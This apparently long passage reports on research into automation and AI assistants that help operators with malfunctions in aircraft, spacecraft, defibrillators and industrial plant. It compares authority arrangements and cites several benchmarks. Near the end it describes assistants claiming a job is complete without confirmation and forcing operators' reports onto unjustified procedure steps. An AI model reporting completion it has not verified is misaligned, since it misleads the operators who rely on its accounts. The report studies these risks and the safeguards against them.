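|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 20 minutes | 61% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 requests a minute increases the work by 80 percent but makes the average time five times as long, because an operator cannot use earlier idle minutes to handle later requests. When requests bunch together, a backlog forms, and the operator can clear it only with spare time. At 0.9 requests a minute, only a tenth of the operator's time is spare. At one request a minute or more, the backlog tends to grow without limit.

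The averages depend on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly one minute, they would be 1.5 minutes at the lower rate and 5.5 minutes at the higher one.

All these figures assume that requests arrive independently. Suppose an operator looks after 100 machines, and each makes a request about once every 200 minutes. Together they make 0.5 requests a minute, which one person can handle comfortably. If the faults were independent, ten or more requests would arrive in the same minute about once in 11,000 years.

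Now a power cut makes all 100 machines send requests at once. The operator needs about 100 minutes to answer them all, and the average wait for an answer is about 50 minutes instead of 2. To answer all of them in 5 minutes, the company would need 20 operators, who would be busy only 2.5 percent of the time on an ordinary day.

If a company grew to 1,000 machines, with ten operators sharing one queue, independent requests would hardly wait, and the average time to completion would fall from 2 minutes to barely more than one. But the requests from a power cut that affected every machine would still take about 100 minutes to clear. The company could have excellent response times for years without learning how it would cope with such a fault.

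Timeouts can make the backlog worse. If each machine resends its request after five minutes without a response, the repeats join the queue unless the software detects the duplicates. A late answer can also be useless. "The intersection is clear" may be false by the time the car receives it, and the car would then have to send another request.

### Grouping, ranking and suppressing requests

If one answer can settle many requests, the software should group them, but this removes only the work that the requests have in common. During a power outage, for example, every car can get the same message about why the traffic lights are dark, but whether a pedestrian is crossing must still be checked for each car.

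The software can also rank the requests that remain, as the metalevel procedures in PRS did with the shuttle program's tasks. It makes sense to rank them by deadline. Suppose an operator gets these three requests at the same moment:

| Request | Time it takes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| C | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

In the order A, B, C, the operator finishes B after 7 minutes, 4 minutes too late. In the order B, C, A, all three finish on time. For one operator with a fixed list of jobs, taking the earliest deadline first will meet every deadline if any order can. If no order can, the software has to consider which failure would do the most harm. Both approaches need deadline estimates, which a simple list of alarms does not provide.

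Suppressing messages is riskier. Hayashi and colleagues describe a plan for the shuttle that would have identified the parent's message and hidden the "daughter" messages, but NASA never used it. The danger is that a hidden message could come from a second fault. Colombano and colleagues distinguish a light bulb that is dark because the power is off from one that has burned out, but the two look the same while the power is off.

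Suppose a power surge disables a supply unit, and the software hides the alarms from the 20 devices connected to it. If the surge had a 1 percent chance of damaging each device, independently of the others, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one hidden alarm indicates a separate fault. The software should therefore keep the hidden messages and check each device again once the power is back. Any device that does not recover needs its own diagnosis.

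This also limits how far operators can trust the fewest-failures method in ACAWS. A single parent failure usually best explains a sudden cascade, but after an event like the Qantas engine failure, many parts really are broken. Spirkovska and colleagues report that the company behind the diagnostic software warned against relying too heavily on the method.

A rule for hiding messages can fail, as one did on Flight 32, an A380. ECAM holds some messages back until a certain stage of flight. Some normally appear after landing, once the last engine has been off for five minutes. On that flight, damaged wiring made it impossible to shut down one engine from the cockpit, and it ran for about three hours after landing, until firefighters drowned it with foam. Those messages stayed hidden while it ran. A rule for hiding messages needs a time limit or a manual override, in case a fault prevents the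 event that would normally bring them back.

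## Which actions should the software take itself?

Software can shorten a queue of requests by carrying out some steps itself, if designers can decide which steps are suitable. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) wrote explicit rules for making this choice in airliners and tested the resulting checklist with pilots.

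### The Delft rules

Linskens and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, started from Boeing's electronic checklist, which already senses the positions of many switches. They assumed that the aircraft could also move those switches, and divided the steps as follows:

| Kind of step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| A sensed item, such as an ordinary switch | Software |
| A timer or a landing-distance calculation | Software |
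| A choice between branches that sensors can settle | Software |
| A step that no sensor can detect | Pilots |
| A step that both pilots must agree on aloud | Pilots |
| A switch with a protective guard | Pilots |
| An action that only maintenance staff can undo | Pilots |

The steps that need agreement include moving an engine's thrust lever and disconnecting a generator.

A pilot presses a button to start the automation for a checklist and can stop it at any time. The press is a form of consent, but it covers every automated step in the list. The display shows only the information and steps the pilots need, though they can open the full checklist.

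The rules are easy to apply because they use markings already in the checklist or on the panel. But they classify an action by its switch, regardless of the situation. On Qantas Flight 32, moving fuel between tanks could have fed a leak in the damaged wing. If the switches for that transfer had no guard and needed no agreement, the Delft rules would have assigned the step to the software, and the crew would have had to spot the danger before pressing the button.

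Leaving the pilot to press the button also has a drawback. Inagaki cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which tired people handling several tasks were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

### The test with 12 pilots

Linskens and colleagues tested the design on 12 airline pilots in a touchscreen version of a Boeing 737 cockpit. Six used the automated checklist and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's. Each pilot dealt with an electrical failure, which brought up 12 checklists, and a hydraulic leak, which had only one substantial checklist. They had to answer radio calls but did not have to fly the aircraft.

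The table shows the median results.

| Measure | Electrical, standard | Electrical, automated | Hydraulic, standard | Hydraulic, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the checklists | 729 s | 501 s | 322 s | 187 s |
| Total time to finish them | 833 s | 602 s | 349 s | 240 s |
| Time to choose an airport | 475 s | 233 s | 329 s | 158 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 150) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
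| Situation awareness rating | 18.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

Time spent on the checklists fell by 31.3 percent for the electrical failure and 42.0 percent for the hydraulic one. Both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.033 and 0.046), which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.07 and 0.09. The differences in total time were not significant, so the evidence for a time saving is suggestive but not strong.

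The pilots with the automated checklist were also younger and less experienced, averaging 6,800 flying hours compared with 10,150. These differences could have helped them use a touchscreen or made them slower to diagnose the fault.

Linskens and colleagues found no significant change in workload or situation awareness (the pilots' grasp of what was happening), but with six pilots in each group, the test could easily have missed a real change. Three of the four medians were worse with automation, and all the pilots who used it wanted more feedback about what it had done.

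The faster pilots did not necessarily make better decisions. After the electrical failure, the nearest airport offered only a type of approach that some airlines prohibit with that fault. No pilot in either group considered whether the approach was still allowed. The checklists did not mention this issue, so completing them faster could not help pilots notice it.

Linskens and colleagues did not study complacency, automation bias or loss of skill. Their experiment therefore shows what automation might save when it works, but not how well pilots would notice if it took a wrong action.

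### How much of a checklist could software do?

In a companion study, *Quantifying automatable checklist items on a commercial flightdeck*, Reitsma, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) went through 1,626 items in 159 checklists for a Boeing 737. They judged that software could handle 39 percent of the items, which would cut the average checklist from 6.5 items to 4. They warn that the reduction in items does not translate directly into time saved, because reading a long note takes longer than moving a switch.

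The best candidates for automation were steps that reconfigure the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and air systems. These systems usually have backups, clear limits and well-defined procedures. The 737 already automatically disconnects some electrical equipment when there is not enough power. People would still have to close doors, talk to the cabin crew and look out of the window at the wing.

Reitsma and colleagues also had pilots perform any step that strongly affects how the aircraft flies, including thrust, flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and trim. A pilot who may have to take over from the autopilot needs to know how these are set.

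This conflicts with Inagaki's proposal that the aircraft in the Cali crash should have retracted its speed brake automatically. Doing so would have helped the climb that the pilots had already begun. By contrast, MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the trim against the pilots' efforts because of one faulty sensor. An exception seems reasonable when the pilots' own actions make their aim clear, provided the display shows them what has moved.

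### Does a defibrillator need a button?

Defibrillators allow a direct comparison between consent and full automation. A semi-automatic defibrillator waits for a bystander to press a button before it delivers a shock. This gives the bystander a chance to check that nobody is touching the patient, but they may press the button late or not at all.

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, randomly assigned 236 new medical students to a semiautomatic or an automatic defibrillator. The students used a training device on a manikin without instruction, then again a week later after a 15-minute general lecture on defibrillation.

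| Result | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock, no instruction | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Delivered a shock safely, no instruction | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Delivered a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Delivered no shock, after the lecture | 0 of 118 | 3 of 118 |

Surprisingly, the device without a button was slower. A built-in delay accounts for 3 seconds of the difference, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that the voice prompts account for some of the rest. The three students who delivered no shock had looked for a shock button and switched the device off by mistake. These failures, and recorded times of up to 95 seconds, contradict the paper's statement that after the lecture everyone delivered a shock within a minute.

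In the first test, 10 of the 236 students across both devices delivered no shock. In the second test, all 118 students with the semi-automatic device pressed the button. Real bystanders may hesitate more than students who know that the patient is a manikin.

We can roughly estimate how many missed presses would justify removing the button. Beckers and colleagues cite a 10 percent fall in survival for each minute of delay. If we treat that as 10 percentage points, the extra 4.6 seconds after the lecture lowers survival by about 0.8 points. Suppose a prompt shock would save 70 patients in 100 and a patient who gets no shock dies. The fully automatic device would then save more patients if more than about 1 percent of bystanders failed to press the button. If its users also switched it off as often as these students did, the threshold would be nearly 4 percent.

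Data from real emergencies do not show whether failures to press are that common. *Community Cardiac Arrest as a Challenge for Emergency Medical Services in Poland* reports an average of 7 seconds between the end of the rhythm analysis and the shock, so any wait for a button press was short. However, this average covers only cases where a shock was given. *Association of subsequent treated shockable rhythm with outcomes*, a Japanese study, cites a 4 percent error rate in defibrillator use but does not specify how many of the errors were missed presses.

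The shock button does not seem to protect people near the patient very well. In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008), a bystander touched a manikin's arm while an untrained rescuer used either a fully automatic or a semi-automatic defibrillator. Both people were clear of the manikin during the shock in 34 percent of cases with the fully automatic device and 18 percent with the semi-automatic one, which has the button. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic device's additional instructions may explain the difference.

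This result is weaker than it looks because the analysis left out 26 of the 176 participants. Those included were 68 users of the automatic device and 82 of the other, so the exclusions may have affected the two groups unequally. But poor safety was common with both devices. In another simulation, reported in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 people failed to clear others away before the shock.

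Serious harm to bystanders may be rare. The 2009 review *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* found 29 reported adverse events from shocks to people other than the patient, though many minor shocks probably go unreported. The studies give no clear reason to require operators to press a shock button, but removing the button without redesigning the prompts can create new errors.

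### An engine failure during takeoff

A pilot whose engine fails on the runway has even less time than a bystander with a defibrillator. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

According to Inagaki, pilots near V1 have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognize the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. In an example from BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an aircraft that begins stopping 2 seconds after V1 needs another 500 feet and runs off the end of the runway.

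Inagaki built a probability model to find out who should make this decision. In the model, an alert can be false, and the pilot can misunderstand the situation or hesitate. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and reached three conclusions:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
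- At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) conclude more generally from the model that automation should have control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the aircraft is still below V1 when an alert sounds. The software would stop at once, whereas the pilot might recognize a false alert but might also stop too late. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are genuine, *h* the chance that the pilot stops too late after a genuine alert, and *L* the extra loss from a late stop. Let *d* be the chance that the pilot recognizes a false alert, and *F* the loss from an unnecessary stop. The software should act if

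*q* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *d* × *F*.

The left side is the expected cost of the pilot's delay, and the right side is the expected benefit of the pilot's judgement. With invented values, the comparison looks like this:

| Quantity | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pilot stops too late, *h* | 0.1% | 20% |
| Extra loss from a late stop, *L* | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the pilot recognizes a false alert, *d* | 80% | 50% |
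| Loss from an unnecessary stop, *F* | 1 | 5 |
| Share of genuine alerts above which the software should act | 94% | 20% |

Near V1, letting the software stop the takeoff can be better than waiting for the pilot to confirm, even if most of its alerts are false, because a late stop does much more harm than an unnecessary one.

That standard is hard to meet because engine failures are rare. Suppose an engine fails at this point in 1 takeoff in 100,000, and the sensor never misses a failure. If the sensor also gives a false alert in 1 takeoff in 100,000, half of its alerts are genuine and the software should act near V1. If it gives a false alert in 1 takeoff in 20,000, it is still right on 99.995 percent of normal takeoffs, but only about 17 percent of its alerts are genuine, so the pilot should decide whether to stop.

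A clearer display is another option. The alert "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 but "go" afterwards, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

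Some aircraft already use software to influence the pilot's decision about whether to abort a takeoff, without making that decision. If an engine catches fire, the software may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has reached 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. This makes the pilot less likely to try to stop when it is too late.

Software that detects engine failures would address only some high-speed rejected takeoffs. According to OPSGROUP's *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1*, engine problems cause fewer than a quarter of them. Others follow burst tyres, bird strikes, vibration or a call from air traffic control. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a study in which almost half of high-speed rejections were the wrong decision. Pilots did poorly in that study, but software might do no better with a strange vibration that no sensor can identify.

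### Reasons to keep a person in charge

Operators can sometimes catch a wrong diagnosis, which is a good reason for software to ask for their consent when they have time to check. With only seconds left, they can do little more than accept or reject the alert. Designers then have to build the check into the software, for example by requiring two sensors to agree. In the takeoff example, suppose each sensor gives a false alert in 1 takeoff in 20,000. If their errors were independent, more than 99.9 percent of the alerts given by both sensors would be genuine. Shared faults would lower that percentage.

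An operator's freedom to reject an instruction can also be dangerous. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the collision of two aircraft over southern Germany on 1 July 2002. Their collision-avoidance systems had coordinated to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both crews descended.

McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, argues that high levels of automation are appropriate for functions that are very reliable and not very critical. This works well for routine switches, but people have too little time to perform some of the most critical actions. For example, some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond. In this case, the need for speed outweighs the usual caution about automating critical functions.

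A second reason to keep a person in the loop is that they may know something no instrument measures, as when a pilot on Qantas Flight 32 inspected the wing from the cabin. Nobody could do that in the 2 seconds before V1, but some checks are faster. A bystander using a defibrillator can see at a glance whether someone is touching the patient. The defibrillator studies suggest that people often fail to use such information, so a clear prompt to look may matter more than the shock button.

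Asking first is more justified when an action is hard to undo. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* requires operator confirmation before a system completes "critical, hazardous, irreversible, or destructive commands". The requirement's stated purpose is to prevent accidental commands. Confirmation does less to prevent commands that an operator gives intentionally but in error, such as shutting down the wrong engine after a misdiagnosis.

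When only seconds remain, waiting can be as irreversible as acting. NASA's requirements for automated systems generally keep people in ultimate control, except when there is too little time for a person to intervene successfully. That exception does not explicitly cover the confirmation requirement, which is in a different section, so designers of a fast protective system would have to decide which principle takes priority.

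One solution is to get the operator's approval in advance. Before each flight, many pilots already agree which events, such as an engine fire or failure, would make them abandon a takeoff at high speed. They could also approve an automatic stop for those events before the aircraft starts to move. The pilots would still make the decision, but they could not take account of anything unexpected that happened later.

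Accountability is harder to resolve. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticizes designs in which automation "grabs the controls" and people become passive overseers, and calls instead for shared responsibility and automation whose behaviour people can understand. Keeping a person nominally in charge does not achieve this if they have only half a second to object. For actions that fast, responsibility should lie mainly with the people who designed and approved the rule. NASA requires automated systems to record their operation, which would help investigators determine whether the rule or the equipment was at fault.

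### Choosing an arrangement for each step

Before automating a step, designers need to know whether the software can sense the step's effect, how often the diagnosis is wrong, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and whether an operator could add useful information in time. The table applies these criteria to some examples.

| Step | What matters most | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup power supply | The effect is easy to sense and to undo | The software acts and informs the operator |
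| Closing a motorized valve during a slow leak | There is time to check where the leak is | Consent, or veto if the operator may be away |
| Shutting down an engine in cruise | A mistake could remove the only good engine | The pilots act after checking the instruments |
| Giving a patient a shock | Delay does harm, but someone may be touching the patient | Either kind of defibrillator, with clear prompts |
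| Stopping an aircraft just below V1 | A late stop is much worse than an unnecessary one | The software acts, if enough alerts are genuine |

Whether the software should act itself can also depend on the operator's condition. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an autonomous landing system that safely handled a real emergency after cabin pressurization failed. A pilot can lose consciousness in thin air, which is a reason for the software not to wait for consent.

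Even for one valve, the best arrangement depends on what designers want to improve. Inagaki describes a computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki in which a tube ruptures in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The emergency procedure includes closing a valve to stop coolant flowing through a pipe. The simulation compared consent, veto, and automatic action followed by a report to the operator. Veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the task, while automatic action put the least mental load on the operator. Consent was best on neither measure, but a plant might still prefer it if closing the wrong valve would do more harm than a short delay.

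## How well do AI assistants guide people through a malfunction?

In most of the systems described so far, engineers decided in advance which requests the software could make and which answers it would accept. An AI assistant allows a freer exchange, in which the operator describes the problem in ordinary words and the assistant suggests a likely cause and something to check or change. When the operator reports the result, the assistant updates its diagnosis and suggests the next step. Many recent assistants use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write sentences.

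Letting operators describe a malfunction in their own words is useful when they don't know what a part is called or which procedure applies. But the software then has to interpret those descriptions, which is harder than reading a switch position.

### Where an error can enter

Suppose an operator notices a strange noise near a pump. The conversation can go wrong at any of these points:

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
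|---|---|---|
| The operator reports a symptom | The report is vague or mistaken | "The pump sounds odd", when the noise comes from a fan beside it |
| The assistant interprets the report | It reads too much into the words | It records the pump as faulty |
| The assistant proposes a cause | It overlooks another cause that fits | It blames a worn bearing and ignores a loose mounting |
| The assistant suggests an action | It recommends a repair too early | It asks for a new bearing before anyone has inspected the old one |
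| The operator acts and reports back | The operator changes the wrong part, or reports only that the job is done | "Replaced it", with no word about the noise |
| The assistant revises its view | It keeps conclusions that depended on the earlier mistake | The operator mentions the fan, but the assistant keeps asking about the pump |

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how the exchange should work. The readings fit either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, so the assistant asks the operator to look at the filter. It then uses the answer and the sensor data together to update its diagnosis.

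How far it should update depends on the exact answer. In this invented example, the two causes are equally likely at first:

| Operator's answer | Chance of this answer if the filter is clogged | Chance if the sensor is faulty | Resulting chance of a clogged filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's blocked" | 70% | 2% | 97% |
| "It looks a bit dusty" | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| "It's clean" | 5% | 78% | 6% |

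The answer "a bit dusty" gives the assistant almost no information, because many working filters are dusty. If the assistant treats it as "blocked", it will be 97 percent confident in a diagnosis when it should be 56 percent confident. It should instead ask an easier question, such as whether light passes through the filter.

### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Dutta and colleagues worked on Daphne-AT, an assistant for astronauts too far from Earth to get quick help from mission control. It deals with faults in life support, the equipment that keeps a crew's air and water usable. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that it monitors live readings and takes most of its answers from a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked entries covering components, their faults and the procedures for fixing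 them.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested the assistant on 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each person tried to resolve five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. They followed real procedures, but in a virtual 3D model of a spacecraft habitat rather than on real equipment. The paper calls the faults time-sensitive but gives no time limit.

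| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload score | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The success rate rose from 54 to 82 percent, a large improvement for so small an experiment. But Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of Daphne-AT could not use anything the operator observed. The improvement therefore shows the value of finding the fault and the right procedure quickly. Because this version did not revise its diagnosis in conversation, the experiment did not test how well an assistant can do so.

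### Daphne-AT with trained professionals

The team then moved to HERA, a mock spacecraft habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live for weeks at a time. On the first mission, in late 2021, each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked on six harder faults as a group, again using the assistant for half of them. The faults were simulated, but the crew, unlike the students, handled physical hardware.

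Selva and colleagues reported significant improvements in all their early results, but the full campaign was less favourable. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the news service of the researchers' own university, the students had resolved more faults in less time with the assistant, but it made no significant difference to the time taken by the HERA crews, which included NASA engineers and pilots.

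Selva thinks training and experience explain part of this, because the professionals had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults. That is plausible, since someone who already knows the procedure gains little from software that finds it. But the habitat also differed from the laboratory in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. The study was also small and could easily have missed a modest time saving. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts 16 people over four 45-day missions, although the university's article describes eight crews of four.

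Daphne-AT could take spoken questions, but its speech recognition worked much worse in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The team had to add a dictionary so that the software could tell "two" from "to" and "too". Crew members also needed a spoken wake word so that they could talk to it with their hands full of equipment. The team eventually dropped the language interface for that campaign. An assistant for physical repairs has to work for a person who cannot type, which many text-only tests don't check.

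### Explanations and trust

Later experiments tested the effect of making Daphne's diagnoses less reliable. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), each of 30 people used an assistant of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. Explanations improved people's performance and increased their trust. The assistant's accuracy affected how many faults people diagnosed correctly but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it.

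If that holds more widely, people may trust a poor assistant about as much as a good one, which would worsen the automation bias described earlier. But each level of accuracy had only about ten people, so a moderate effect on trust could have gone unnoticed.

The kind of explanation also matters. In a further experiment, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) compared rough likelihoods with numerical ones backed by detailed reasons (*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*). People did worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, and the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. A reason such as "the flow fell but the fan speed did not" gives the operator two readings to check, which "probably the filter" alone does not.

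### Tracing faults over a long conversation

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can trace a fault through a long exchange. It gives the models fault trees, diagrams that start from a visible failure and branch down to its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the failure above, and an AND gate means that all of them have to be present.

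The benchmark has 126 trees, which average 140 entries each and cover failures such as a ventilator breakdown or a blackout. Experts wrote the first three trees, language models generated the others, and experts reviewed them. Wang and colleagues made 3,130 Chinese-language test cases from these trees.

A smaller language model, rather than a person, plays the user and is given the list of faults. At each turn, the assistant can ask about one fault or propose one repair. The simulated user answers vaguely, for instance that the part that processes signals seems warmer than before. At some point, it also corrects an earlier statement, which changes the right answer. To pass, the assistant must find every fault in the corrected version and propose the right repair for each, without reporting any extra faults.

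Wang and colleagues tested five models on 372 of the cases. The table shows the percentage that each model solved.

| Model | 1–2 faults | 3–4 faults | 5 or more faults | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7 | 37.9 | 31.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

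Gemini led Claude by only three cases, so the ranking at the top means little. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The difficulty seems to come from the conversation, not the trees. In a separate, easier test, Wang and colleagues told the models which basic faults were present and asked them to trace the paths leading to those faults. DeepSeek got 97 percent of the trees completely right, but it solved only 38 percent of conversations of similar difficulty. The newer GPT-5.5 got all the trees completely right.

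The user's corrections account for some of that gap. Without them, DeepSeek solved 59 percent of all cases instead of 41 percent. In one failure, the user admitted misjudging a pump and warned that later answers might be wrong too. The model still treated two of the pump's parts as ruled out and went on to the third, when it should have checked the parts again.

For four of the five models, the most common mistakes were in planning, such as repeating a question the user had already answered. Other mistakes could be more expensive. When a user reported that a generator sounded different as it turned, one model diagnosed a faulty rotor and recommended repairing or replacing it without checking the two other causes listed in the tree.

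The cases take about 41 turns on average, so even a low error rate adds up. An assistant that made an uncorrected mistake in 1.5 percent of turns would get through only 54 percent of 41-turn conversations without one. That is close to Gemini's score, although real mistakes are not spread so evenly.

The length of the conversations is also a problem. The models averaged 43 to 52 turns per case, and a person might need a minute or more for each check. At that pace, the tank in the earlier example, which empties in 12 minutes, would be empty long before the conversation ended.

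The test is harder than real life in one respect, because the simulated user's instructions forbid it to state plainly whether a fault is present, while a real operator can usually give a straight answer. The test is easier in other respects. The simulated user always corrects its mistake, whereas real people may never notice theirs. It also correctly reports whether the assistant's proposed repair worked, and nobody has to find or reach the right part.

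### When the report does not fit the procedure

One way to keep a language model from inventing steps is to restrict it to a written procedure. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *DiagFlowBench*, tested the weakness of this approach, which is that operators can say things the procedure does not cover. They wrote 1,676 conversations based on 50 of a manufacturer's troubleshooting flowcharts, for problems such as a conveyor belt that drifts to one side. In half of the conversations, the operator sometimes says something outside the flowchart. The correct response is then to ask for clarification, refer the problem to someone else or steer the operator back to the procedure.

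When the report fitted the flowchart, the ten models chose the right next step 70 to 85 percent of the time. When it did not, they invented a step in 2 to 9 percent of cases. In 16 to 67 percent of cases, they chose a real step that nothing in the report justified, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call forced mapping.

For example, suppose the question in the flowchart is which way a belt drifts, and the operator replies that there is a smell of burning. If the model responds with "loosen the left tensioner", it has quoted the manual accurately, so its response would pass a check that the step exists. The operator would probably find it convincing for the same reason.

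This could happen often, since up to a fifth of the shuttle's cases fitted no written procedure. An assistant therefore needs a way to report that the manual does not cover the problem, and engineers need to test that the assistant does so. The prompts in this experiment included an instruction for the models to hold back when nothing matched, but it was one of several instructions.

Some models also failed to detect that a procedure had ended, so an operator who had just fixed a machine could get another request to adjust it. The best model detected the end 98.5 percent of the time and the worst only 39 percent.

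The operators' lines followed a fixed script whatever the model recommended, so the experiment counts wrong advice but cannot show how often people would follow it.

A misleading report does less harm when the assistant can check the machine for itself. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave three AI agents inaccurate fault reports about computer networks that the agents could inspect directly. When a real fault existed, the agents proposed the right repair almost every time, even if the report named the wrong device or cause. The danger was a report of a nonexistent fault, because only then did the outcome depend on whether the agent verified the report or believed it. An assistant that relies on a person to look at a filter or a valve cannot check the report this way, so it should compare the report with whatever sensor readings it has.

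### Did anyone carry out the repairs?

Several other recent studies test AI guidance for technical work, but they differ greatly in how much people actually did.

In *WIP* (Ash and Hu, 2026), a fourth-year engineering student used a language model to help debug physical circuits. Ash and Hu analysed the chat logs and interviewed the student, and report that the model handled ordinary-language descriptions of circuits and improved the student's confidence. The study had one participant and no comparison, so it cannot show that the model helped the student find faults faster or more often. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success, because it can rise even when the advice is wrong.

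*NuHF Claw* (2026) had three graduate students follow nuclear reactor shutdown procedures with an AI agent's support, using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each student circled an action on a card when reading it and marked a cross after carrying it out. The students reported completing the steps themselves, though the simulator could in principle have checked them.

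*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o to live data from a test rig with pumps and heaters. The model recommended raising power in 5 percent steps with 30-second pauses, and it flagged impossible readings such as negative flow. These results concern the quality of its advice during a normal start-up, and a malfunction with several misleading readings would be a harder test.

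Two other studies graded only written answers. For *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an equipment assistant's replies to six prompts, two of them about troubleshooting. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) used 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. Real questions are useful because they are as incomplete and confused as the ones an assistant will get. But a repair can still fail after a good answer if the person slips with a screwdriver or misreads the result.

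Larger trials are possible. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people into four groups in a simulated chemical-plant control room, with different combinations of alarm management, on-screen procedures and AI support. A design like this can separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of having the procedure on the screen, which the first Daphne-AT experiment could not do because it compared using the assistant with not using it.

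### Keeping a record outside the conversation

An AI assistant can easily write "the valve is now closed" when it has asked someone to close it but has no confirmation that they did. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) address this risk at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. Their rule is that an agent's plan, its memory of an approval or its statement that a job is complete must never replace the official record of what someone authorized or what the equipment did.

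The agents there send commands to instruments themselves, so people mostly approve actions instead of moving switches. Du and colleagues recommend that the control software, not the language model, enforce safety limits for equipment. It should also reject new commands while an instrument is busy, record every command and let an operator take over at once. For irreversible actions, they want the system to be able to wait for an operator's approval.

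A false alarm on the International Space Station shows why the records need to be separate. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a proposed assistant for Mars crews. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian part of the station. Controllers did not find the other expected signs of a leak, and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements showed no ammonia.

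An assistant handling the same fault could keep four records:

| Record | Good evidence | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Readings that fit a faulty data unit and not a leak | The assistant's most likely explanation |
| Authorization | A person's approval of this restart | Approval remembered from an earlier fault |
| Execution | The unit's own log of the restart | A message that the restart is complete |
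| Recovery | Air measurements that show no ammonia | The alarm has stopped |

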